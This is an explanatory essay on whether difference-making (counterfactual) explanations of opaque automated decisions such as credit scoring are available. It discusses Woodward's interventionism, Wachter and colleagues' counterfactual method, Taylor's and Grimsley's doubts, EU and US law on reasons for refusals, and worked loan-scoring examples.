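# Why difference-making explanations of opaque automated decisions may be unavailable

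## What is a difference-making explanation of an automated decision?

An automated decision is an outcome for a person, such as a refused loan, that an organisation reaches by running their data through a computer model and applying a fixed rule to the result. Banks, insurers, courts and online platforms use such systems. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) gives the example of British school grades in 2020, when a calculation replaced final examinations for many pupils during the COVID-19 pandemic. The calculation took each school's expected performance into account, pupils at underperforming schools got lower grades, and there was a public outcry. People affected by such decisions want to know why they were made, and for about a decade lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over whether those people have a right to an explanation and what would count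 as one.

A difference-making explanation is one candidate. It names the inputs that, had they been different, would have changed the outcome.

Most automated decisions have two parts, a model and a decision rule. The model is a function that takes a list of inputs (or features), such as income and savings, and returns a number, the score. The decision rule compares the score with a threshold. In machine learning, a training algorithm produces the function by adjusting internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of past cases as closely as possible. The resulting system is often opaque, meaning that people who need to know the grounds for a decision cannot work them out by inspecting the system, because it is secret, because they lack the skill or because it is too complex.

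Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants as follows, with all amounts in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings − debt

The bank lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 10 and a debt of 10 scores 20 + 5 − 10 = 15, and the bank refuses. An income of 50 would have raised the score to 20, as would savings of 20 or a debt of 5. The question of why the bank refused therefore has at least three true answers, even though the formula fits on one line and no part of it is hidden.

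### The but-for test and Woodward's definition

Lawyers have an old test for whether something made a difference: "but for the defendant's action, would the victim have been harmed as she was?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. Its appeal is easy to see. If the harm would have happened anyway, it seems odd to trace it to the defendant. (Courts do depart from the test where two causes were each sufficient for the harm, a complication that automated decisions share.)

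The test needs one refinement when applied to the loan. Whether the bank would have refused but for an income of 40 depends on what income replaces it. With an income of 41, the applicant scores 15.5 and is still refused; with 50, the bank approves the loan. An input is thus a difference maker for a decision if some other permissible value of it, with all other inputs unchanged, would have produced a different decision. The same definition applies to a set of inputs changed together. A useful explanation has to name the input and give the alternative value.

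The philosopher James Woodward built a more general account in 2003, and it starts from the idea of an experiment. An intervention on a variable X, with respect to a second variable Y, is a manipulation of X that can affect Y only by way of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has four conditions for this:

- The intervention alone fixes the value of X.
- It does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. (A doctor who hands out a useless drug violates this condition if the patients recover through the placebo effect.)
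- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through X.

X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y while interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed at some value.

This definition fits computer models unusually well. An analyst at the bank can type 50 into the income field, leave the other fields alone and run the model again, which meets all four conditions. An epidemiologist, by contrast, can hardly change a person's smoking without changing something else about them.

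The phrase "at some value" separates Woodward's definition from the but-for test. Another applicant, with an income of 20, savings of 10 and a debt of 5, scores 10 and is refused. Paying off the whole debt would raise the score only to 15, which is still a refusal, and a debt cannot fall below zero, so debt on its own is not a difference maker for this person's decision. But debt is still a direct cause of the bank's decisions in Woodward's sense, because at an income of 40 and savings of 10, reducing the debt from 10 to 5 turns a refusal into an approval. An auditor who wants to know what the system responds to needs Woodward's general claim, but the refused applicant mostly needs to know what would have changed their own decision.

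According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward holds that a causal explanation combines a generalisation with the facts of the case, so that one can derive both what happened and what would have happened had those facts been different. This standard also excludes irrelevant factors. If a man takes birth control pills, the pills do not explain why he does not get pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. By this measure the bank's formula is a rich explanation, because it gives the score the applicant would have had under any combination of income, savings and debt, whereas "With an income of 50 you would have got the loan" covers only a single case.

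### The search for the nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) thought that most people may only need explanations of single cases, and in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* they proposed giving people counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation states a change to some inputs, with all others constant, that would have produced a different result, and ideally it states the smallest such change. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might be told that they would have received it on £45,000. These explanations had three aims: to help the person understand the decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what to change to get a better result in future. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the internal logic of the model.

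They find the smallest change by solving an optimisation problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual list of inputs, and x′ is the altered list that the search is meant to find. The function f is the trained model, with its weights held fixed, so f(x′) is the score for the altered inputs. The target score is y′, which is 20 in the loan example. The squared term measures how far the altered inputs' score is from the target, d(x, x′) measures how far the altered inputs are from the actual ones, and λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts relative to changing the inputs.

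The distance measure d adds up the changes, input by input:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The index k runs over the inputs, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. This is the median distance between people's values for that input and the median value in a body of data. Dividing by MADₖ puts inputs with different units and spreads on one scale, so a change of £5,000 counts for less in an input that varies widely from person to person than in one that hardly varies.

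Suppose this deviation among the bank's past applicants is 20 for income, 10 for savings and 2 for debt. Raising income from 40 to 50 then has a distance of 10/20 = 0.5, raising savings to 20 has a distance of 1, and cutting debt to 5 has a distance of 2.5. The income change is the nearest counterfactual, although the debt change is the smallest in pounds. Combining changes would not give a nearer one, because a unit of distance adds 10 points to the score through income but only 5 through savings and 2 through debt. Sums of absolute differences tend to concentrate the change in one variable like this, and Wachter and colleagues chose such a sum partly because a person can remember and act on one change more easily than on many. The plain sum of squared differences would instead have changed all three variables for this applicant, to an income of about 41.7, savings of 11.7 and a debt of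 6.7.

In practice, one maximises over λ by solving for x′ at a low λ, then raising λ and solving again until the score is close enough to the target. With the figures above, a λ of 0.01 leaves the applicant's income at 40, because the penalty for missing the target is too small to outweigh any change in income. A λ of 0.1 gives an income of 49 and a score of 19.5, and a λ of 1 gives 49.9 and 19.95. A score of 19.95 is still a refusal, so the bank would have to round the income up.

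Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their law school entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights. They asked what would have had to differ for each of five students to get an average prediction. With unweighted squared distances, some answers were nonsense, including grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose real averages were 2.7 and 3.7. With the weighted distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead. For the two black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white.

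That last result is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depended on. A counterfactual also has to describe a possible case as well as a near one. They warn that, for images, the same kind of search finds alterations that people can barely see but that flip the classification.

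### The model and the world it models

These explanations concern what makes a difference to the model's output, which can differ from what makes a difference in the world. A standard example in the literature on causation is the barometer, whose reading drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If somebody turns the dial by hand, a model that forecasts storms from barometer readings will change its forecast, but this will not affect the weather. Likewise, income may decide whether the bank's model approves a loan even if higher pay would not make this applicant more likely to repay.

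The distinction also matters when a person acts on an explanation. The analyst's intervention changes only the income field, but a real pay rise usually changes other parts of a person's finances too. If the applicant gets a rise of 6 and has saved 4 of it by the next application, the score is 23 + 7 − 10 = 20 and the applicant gets the loan at an income of 46. "You would have needed 50" is still true of the original refusal, because it assumes that only income changes.

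Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this gap. Their method treats the inputs as independent. They argued that someone checking a file for errors can reasonably treat the errors as independent, and that an accurate causal model of how, for example, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another would be very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay person. This defence works well for understanding and contesting a decision, where the question is what the model did with the data it had, but it is weaker for advice about the future.

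### Taylor's argument

Taylor asks why anyone should want explanations of automated decisions. Her answer starts with transparency, which she values partly because of what it lets people do. They can judge whether a decision was fair, e.g. whether a lender required a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same credit. They can also protect their autonomy. An applicant turned down for a mortgage learns what to change, and a person refused health insurance over an existing condition can look for another insurer or vote for a different system, even though they can't change the condition. The public can also judge whether a technology does wider social harm, as critics say recommendation systems do by spreading conspiracy theories.

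She adds two claims about explanation that she considers fairly uncontroversial. A successful explanation suits its context, and identifying factors that made a difference to an event can explain it, at least in part. Her resulting standard is that people have reason to want explanations that identify difference makers at the level of detail their purpose requires.

Two cases show why the level of detail matters. In one, a bank rejects a mortgage application and tells the applicant that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. This is true, and it may be enough for someone who plans to reapply. But loan history might count because it indicates responsible use of credit, or merely because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably a less fair basis. In the other case, YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles videos the viewer has already watched. The recommendation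 seems less harmless once one learns that the similarity counted because people who watch conspiracy videos are more likely than others to binge.

It seems to me that the two cases call for different kinds of information.

The viewer's question is partly about inputs. Somebody able to rerun the recommender could replace the conspiracy videos in a viewing history with cookery videos and see whether the pull towards similar content weakens. The mortgage applicant asks why loan history earns points at all. The answer lies in the bank's purposes or in the past borrowers whose records trained the model, so changing the finished model's inputs will not reveal it. Taylor treats this question as a demand for reasons, and she doubts that asking an automated system for its reasons is coherent.

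She also makes a separate, simpler argument that it is unclear whether difference-making explanations of automated decisions are reliably available. She sees no barrier in principle when a system is a decision tree or has a small number of predictable parameters. In more complex systems, the obstacles include the complexity itself, the large number of dimensions in which the system operates and the inscrutability of the mathematics by which it arrives at its procedure. She calls it an "open empirical question" whether viable explanations exist for these systems, or soon will, and leaves it to computer science.

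Six years earlier, Wachter and colleagues had called counterfactuals simple to compute and convey. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a system's internal complexity does not by itself prevent anyone from changing an input and observing the new output. Taylor offers no proof or experiment to show that it does. She does have a good reply to the suggestion that an explanation need only be available in principle, even if no actual person can get at it. Fairness, autonomy and protection from harm are goods for actual people, and an explanation that only an idealised being could find does not help an applicant decide whether to appeal.

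Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of by explanations of their decisions. If a system consistently favours the rich, for example, that alone warrants a response, without any inquiry into why. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, similarly argue that the most plausible versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best means to the goods they are meant to secure. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

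### Five senses of "available"

Whether Taylor's doubt is justified depends on what "available" means, and the word covers at least five things.

An explanation has to exist, and in a weak sense one nearly always does. As long as the bank approves anybody, replacing all of a refused applicant's data with an approved applicant's data will reverse the decision. But that tells the applicant almost nothing. It is more useful to know whether changing one input, or a few, would have been enough.

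Someone also has to be able to compute the explanation. This takes a minute of algebra when there are three inputs and a known formula. But when there are hundreds of inputs and nobody can write out the function in a usable form, a short counterfactual may exist that nobody can find in reasonable time, or that nobody can show is the shortest.

A difference-making explanation can also be incomplete. "With an income of 50 you would have got the loan" is true but leaves out savings and debt. One workable route may be enough for an applicant who only wants a loan, but it will not be enough for one who suspects discrimination, because the explanation may omit the input that matters. A search for the nearest counterfactual can miss a difference maker that lies further from the applicant's actual inputs.

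An explanation can also go out of date. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The applicant, who has raised their income to 50 as advised, now scores 20 + 5 − 10 = 15 and is refused again. The explanation is still correct about the first decision, but it has failed as advice. Wachter and colleagues therefore limited their third aim to what would change the result under the current model.

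Finally, the explanation has to reach the person in a form they can use. European law on this point has developed since Taylor wrote. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and scholars have long disputed what that requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the rules in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring. It held that the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is very nearly a counterfactual explanation.

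## Where does the opacity come from, and what does each source block?

An applicant who asks a bank why it refused a loan may not get a useful answer because the model is secret, only a statistician could read it, or even the bank's own statisticians cannot say what it responds to. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, calls these opacity through secrecy, opacity through technical illiteracy, and opacity from machine learning itself and the scale on which it works.

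Secrecy, complexity and a lack of technical skill obstruct difference-making explanations at different points. To find out whether income made the difference to a bank's loan decision, someone has to rerun the model with a different income. Secrecy prevents everyone outside the bank from doing so. Complexity leaves that test possible but hides the overall pattern, so an analyst may not know which of the many possible changes to try. A lack of technical skill can keep the applicant from understanding the explanation even after someone has found a difference maker.

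Philosophers have since classified the sources of opacity slightly differently. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, lists secrecy, complexity, and the inscrutability of both the models and the methods that produce them. He argues that people who exercise power through such systems owe the community a way to check that they do so legitimately. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves out secrecy and lack of skill, and asks what remains opaque to competent people with access to the whole program.

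### How training produces a rule that nobody wrote

Somebody at the bank chose the weights in the loan formula. In machine learning nobody does. A training algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, compares the model's outputs with what happened in past cases and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a common rule is:

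new weight = old weight + 2 × step size × (actual result − prediction) × input

In this example, amounts are in tens of thousands of pounds, the step size is 0.01 and the weights start at zero. The first past borrower had an income of 4, savings of 1 and a debt of 1, and repaid the loan, which the bank records as 1. The model predicts 0, so the weights move to 0.08 for income and 0.02 each for savings and debt. Debt now counts in an applicant's favour, only because one borrower with debt repaid. The second borrower had an income of 2, no savings and a debt of 3, and defaulted, which the bank records as 0. The model predicts 0.22, and the correction lowers the weight on debt to 0.0068. Another defaulter with the same figures lowers it to about −0.003, and from then on debt counts against applicants.

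A programmer wrote the update rule, and anyone with some algebra can read it, but nobody specified that debt should count against an applicant. The system learned that from its training cases, and different cases would have produced different weights. Creel therefore distinguishes at least two algorithms in a machine learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. People who understand the first perfectly may know very little about the second. She describes another technique, genetic programming, in which the gap is even wider. The computer assembles many candidate programs from small fragments, runs them all on a task, swaps and randomly alters the fragments of the most successful ones, and repeats the process. The final program can be long and unintuitive, and the people who set up the process may know only what general type of program it is.

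A trained model with three weights is easy to read. Models get harder to read as they take more inputs and combine them in more ways. Three inputs form three pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A neural network can make the effect of any input depend on any of the others. A modest network with 100 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output has 20,301 adjustable numbers. Lazar describes models that weight billions, and in some cases trillions, of relations among variables.

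Even one extra unit can spoil the simplicity of the loan formula. Suppose that training produces the old formula plus a term that subtracts the following from the score, with amounts in thousands of pounds again:

max(0, 0.5 × income + debt − 33)

The term is zero for the original applicant, who still scores 15 on an income of 40, savings of 10 and a debt of 10. But this applicant can no longer get the loan through income alone. The score reaches 18 at an income of 46 and stays there, because above 46 the new term cancels what the extra income adds. An otherwise identical applicant who owes 8 instead of 10 would score 20 at an income of 46 and get the loan. So income is a difference maker for the second applicant but not for the first, because of a small difference in their debts.

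An analyst who can run the model will discover this in a minute by entering a few incomes, but hardly anyone would find it by reading 20,301 numbers in which hundreds of such terms overlap.

According to Lazar, learned models often lack properties that make a function easy to picture. These include linearity, where a given rise in an input always has the same effect; monotonicity, where more of an input never switches from helping to hurting; and continuity, where a tiny change in an input never makes the output jump. Models that lack these properties can also pick up correlations that no designer would have thought to include. Lazar mentions a notorious study whose model could supposedly predict people's political affiliation from their faces.

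He is equally pessimistic about training. Researchers can describe in general how a deep neural network operates, but in a particular case they adjust the settings until the benchmark results improve: "We don't know why it works—we just know that it does." This may well be right, but it bears less on difference makers than one might think, because people can still test how a finished model responds to changed inputs without knowing why its training procedure made it accurate.

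### What people can fail to know about code they own

Creel writes mainly about science, where people often have full access to their own programs and still complain of opacity. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second and software discards all but about 100. Physicists there considered using deep learning for the sorting. It would be faster, but they could not reconstruct why the software had discarded a given collision, and some of them called the prospect a nightmare.

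She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge of a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Having one kind does not guarantee having the others.

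Even without machine learning, programmers can lose track of what algorithm a system actually follows. Climate models combine separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and fitting these together takes many kludges, which are local fixes that work but have no basis in theory. The combined model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm when the kludges have changed it. Old software in large organisations often has the same problem, and a bank's lending system could easily have it too.

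Her example of structural opacity is more encouraging. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages and got different results. When they tracked down the reasons, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. Comparing outputs, which exposed these errors, is also the basic step in looking for a difference maker.

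Run transparency matters because the cause of a decision may lie outside both the algorithm and the code. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and somebody who studies only the program will never find the fault. More often the problem is in the data. Risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions often count a defendant's past arrests, and in a country where police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, the scores inherit that bias. Creel points out that reading the algorithm or the code does not reveal this bias, and that one has to know how the data came about. A difference-making explanation does not reveal it either, since "with two fewer arrests you would have got a lower score" can be true of a defendant whom the police should not have arrested.

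In neural networks, the opacity comes from the algorithm itself. Someone with the weights can calculate, layer by layer, how each of the network's thousands of units responds to a new image, and so work out how the network will classify it. Even after following every step, they cannot say why the classification was correct or how much each unit contributed. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that this could take more than a lifetime for a long program, and that even a complete examination might not show how the steps together produce the result.

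She also objects to treating knowledge of a few traced paths as knowledge of the whole model. A model may have some input-output paths that anyone can follow and many others that nobody can. This objection applies to counterfactual explanations too, because each one covers only two runs of the model, the actual run and the altered one. This limit matters more to an auditor than to an applicant who only wants to know about one refusal.

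Creel goes further and says that, on some leading philosophical accounts, inputs and outputs alone are not enough to explain a complex model's decisions. She has in mind mechanistic accounts, which require an explanation to identify the parts of a system and the causal relations among them. But Woodward's conditions concern only what happens to one variable when someone intervenes on another, so a difference-making explanation does not have to identify those parts.

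### When the inputs mean nothing to the people concerned

Taylor uses a medical case to support her doubt about whether difference-making explanations are available. In *Impossible Explanations?* (2021), Hamon and colleagues worked through a scenario in which a deep learning system helps diagnose COVID-19 from medical images. They asked whether the system's users could provide the explanations that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for, and saw a serious obstacle in such models' inability to establish clear causal links between the input data and the final decision.

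The model's inputs are pixels, and an analyst can change any of them and rerun the model, just as the bank's analyst can change an income. But an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and it is no use to a patient or a doctor to learn that the diagnosis would have been different if some scattered pixels had been slightly darker. They want to know about things like shadows on the lungs. The model has no input called "shadow on the left lung" that an analyst could switch off. Editing the image to remove a shadow changes thousands of pixels at once, and how they change depends on the editor's idea of what a healthy lung would look like.

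So the case supports a narrower doubt than the word "impossible" suggests. There are difference makers among the pixels, but they are hard to identify in terms that the patient and the doctor use. This is less of a problem for a loan application, because its inputs, such as income and debt, already have names that the applicant understands.

### Secrecy and the right to query

People can learn what would have changed a model's output without seeing its formula, provided they can vary the inputs and see the results. Lazar's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States and whose workings its owner, Northpointe, keeps secret. A defendant cannot enter a different number of arrests and see what happens to the score. The lack of access prevents this more than the secrecy of the formula does, because Northpointe could let defendants vary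 their inputs and show them the resulting scores without disclosing any weights. Lazar's claim that nobody can reach a justified understanding of a secret is therefore too strong when applied to difference makers.

Companies have a reason to be wary of this. In the original loan example, raising income by 10, raising savings by 10 and cutting debt by 5 each close the 5-point gap. An applicant who learns all three facts can work out that a pound of debt counts twice as much as a pound of income or savings, which is the bank's formula up to scale. A complicated model would take longer to work out, but every answer reveals something about it, and a competitor could collect many answers.

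The leading European case on this conflict began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

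The information the agency had given CK was of little use. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The agency provided nothing further, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued the city.

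The Vienna court that heard this second case asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed, at a minimum, the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information. The court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gave judgment on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory.

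The Court found that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed account of every step satisfies that right. The complexity of the operations does not excuse the company from explaining them. The two scores did not match, and the agency has to explain how it arrived at the one that counted.

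The Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find information about variations in a person's data sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This makes a counterfactual one acceptable way to explain profiling of this kind, but it does not oblige companies to provide one. The Court also did not say how many variations a company should report or how it should choose them.

Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court instead of deciding for itself what to withhold. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, so secrecy may still limit what CK learns. The Court also held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a member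 state cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance.

In this case, an explanation that CK can understand may not be one she can check. The expert's list would have let a skilled person recalculate the score and catch a false explanation, but most people could not use it. Burrell attributes this kind of opacity to technical illiteracy. A short statement in plain language solves that problem, but CK would have to take it on trust, and she had already received one account that did not match the actual decision. The Court's solution allows an authority or a judge to see the protected material and check the explanation for her. That seems sensible if the authority has the staff and skills to do it.

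Another European right may eventually cover more cases. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. Scoring people's creditworthiness counts as a high-risk use. CK's right under the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 can also apply where a human makes the final decision with the help of a system's output. Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide such a right.

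Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is not in the chapter that the proposal would delay, but the definition of high-risk systems is. Such a postponement would let companies argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until the definition applies.

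### How American lenders give reasons

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders in the United States to state their reasons for turning down an application. The statement must give specific reasons, include the principal ones and accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored", according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

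For lenders that use scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B describes a way to find these reasons. The lender takes applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark and calculates the average points they earned on each factor. It then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. (Alternatively, it can compare the applicant with all applicants.)

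Suppose that people who only just got a loan from the bank had, on average, an income of 42, savings of 18 and a debt of 10. The original formula gives them 21 points for income, 9 for savings and −10 for debt, a total of 20. The refused applicant got 20, 5 and −10. The largest shortfall is the 4 points for savings, so the bank reports savings as the principal reason. But with the average savings of 18, the applicant would have scored 19 and still been refused. The applicant would have needed savings of 20, and the notice need not mention that figure. The commentary also does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

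American lenders can comply with the law by telling refused applicants where they lagged behind successful ones, which may differ from what would have changed the decision. The two often coincide, and a refused applicant may well guess that more savings would help. But the legal duty does not guarantee a difference-making explanation, so compliance is poor evidence that such explanations are available.

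The method also assumes that each factor contributes its own points. If the model has a term that combines two factors, like the income and debt term above, some of the points belong to both factors jointly. The lender then needs a rule for dividing those points before it can say which shortfall was largest.

For a while, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, took a strict line on complex models. In May 2022 it issued a circular stating that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A second circular, in September 2023, warned that lenders using artificial intelligence or complex models often cannot rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms.

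The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons survived the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) do not concern that duty. One of them removes the "effects test", which allowed challenges to lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the lender intended. This complicates Taylor's proposal to judge automated systems by their outcomes, because the effects test was a legal tool for doing so.

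Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, is probably mistaken in describing a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 on complex algorithms and reasons for refusal. The CFPB's *Recent updates* lists no such circular, and the description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. As of late 2026, lenders with opaque models still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, but the agency's two circulars on how to meet that duty are no longer in effect.

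Some states are adding their own duties. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. In Creel's terms, this gives customers part of what they need for run transparency. If the bank's file lists a debt of 10 when the true figure is 5, the applicant can spot the error, and correcting it raises the score to 20 under the original loan formula. But the data alone do not show which items mattered, so an applicant with several hundred entries on file, all accurate, would still not know what would have changed the decision.

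## If nobody understands the model, can its difference makers still be found?

An applicant with several hundred accurate entries on file could learn which of them mattered if somebody with access changed the entries and reran the model. Some philosophers doubt that this would work for the most complex models. Taylor only called the question open, but Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that causal explanations of deep neural networks, which have several layers of units, are probably impossible. He adds that the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues share many of the same problems.

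### Grimsley's argument from complexity

The argument has four steps:

1. To explain an output causally, one has to find a pattern of counterfactual dependence, i.e. how the output would change if particular parts of the system changed.
2. To find such a pattern, one has to make surgical interventions of the kind Woodward describes, on one part at a time.
3. A deep network has so many interconnected nodes that nobody can disentangle the value of one from the values of the rest, so nobody can change a node surgically.
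4. Nobody can therefore find the pattern, and causal explanations of the network fail.

Grimsley at first calls surgical intervention on a node "likely to be impossible", but he drops the "likely" a few lines later.

He also argues that a non-interpretable system lacks a causal explanation by definition, because calling it non-interpretable means that nobody can establish a pattern of counterfactual dependence for it. This argument works only if he changes his definition, since he has already defined an interpretable algorithm as one for which there is a complete account of the relationships between its steps. Someone can lack that account and still know that a higher income would have changed the result.

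His main case study concerns language-processing networks with an attention layer. Such a network turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, gives each word a weight, and calculates its output from the weighted average of the lists. Researchers had often treated the words with the largest weights as responsible for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this. One of their networks scored film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and it gave 0.01 to a review that included the phrase "what a waste of time". The largest attention weight fell on "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. They found a set that highlighted "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. They also shuffled the weights of each text at random 100 times. For this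 review, the median change in the score was 0.006. (There were exceptions. When a network had correctly picked up diabetes in a hospital record, shuffling the weights changed its prediction a lot, perhaps because a few telling words settle the matter.)

Grimsley also describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith (2019), who deleted many of the attention nodes with the highest weights and found that the model still produced the same output.

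He agrees with both pairs of researchers that attention weights do not explain outputs, but he disagrees about why. He thinks they did not hold enough of the system fixed while they changed the weights, which may be how they got nonsensical alternatives like "was". If they had insisted on surgical interventions, they could have made these on the attention weights but not on the rest of the network, and they still could not have found the pattern of dependence.

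*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects more specifically that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained network might never produce the weights they inserted by hand. Jain and Wallace concede that such weights may be unlikely given the rest of the attention layer. This also weakens Grimsley's case, because he assumes that ordinary training could just as easily have produced these weights.

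The experiments are good evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to difference makers, at least in the kind of network that Jain and Wallace mainly studied, but weak evidence that nobody can find the difference makers. Jain and Wallace judged attention weights partly by a difference-making test. They removed one word at a time from each text, reran the network and recorded how much the output changed. They then compared this ranking of words with the ranking by attention weight, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The average agreement was about 0.3 for film reviews and at most 0.14 for posts about baseball and hockey. They warn that the effect of removing a word is not necessarily the "ground truth" about its importance, but they could measure that effect without understanding any of the network's nodes.

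### Changing inputs instead of nodes

Grimsley's third step concerns the nodes inside a network, but a refused applicant asks about inputs. Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables, and an analyst at the bank can choose the inputs and the decision as that set. An intervention on income then has to leave the other inputs alone, which is easy. It does not have to leave the nodes alone, because they lie on the path from income to the decision. (Even the claim about nodes is doubtful, since a programmer can overwrite the value of a single node while the network runs.)

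One can also prove that a difference maker exists without knowing anything about the model's internals. If the model is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output, and the bank would approve somebody, then replacing a refused applicant's data with that person's reverses the decision. The set of inputs on which the two people differ is therefore a difference maker.

This set may be too large to be useful, but the analyst can shrink it. She undoes one change at a time and reruns the model. If the applicant still gets the loan, she leaves that change undone, and otherwise she restores it. She stops when undoing any one of the remaining changes would bring back the refusal. The set of changes keeps getting smaller, so the process must end, and with 100 inputs it takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 reruns.

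Take the harder version of the loan model, with the extra term that subtracts max(0, 0.5 × income + debt − 33) from the score. The refused applicant has an income of 40, savings of 10 and a debt of 10. An approved customer has an income of 60, savings of 20 and a debt of 8, and scores 27. The analyst starts from the customer's figures:

- She puts the debt back to 10. The score is 23, still an approval, so the debt stays at 10.
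- She puts the savings back to 10. The score is 18, a refusal, so the savings return to 20.
- She puts the income back to 40. The score is 20, an approval, so the income stays at 40.

Only the change in savings is left, and savings of 20 would have got the applicant the loan. She did not need to know that the model has a term combining income and debt.

If she had started by putting back the savings, she would have reached a different result. An income of 60, savings of 10 and a debt of 8 give a score of 22. From there, putting back the debt gives 18 and putting back the income gives 17, and both scores lead to refusal. She would be left with changes to income and debt, each of which is necessary given the other.

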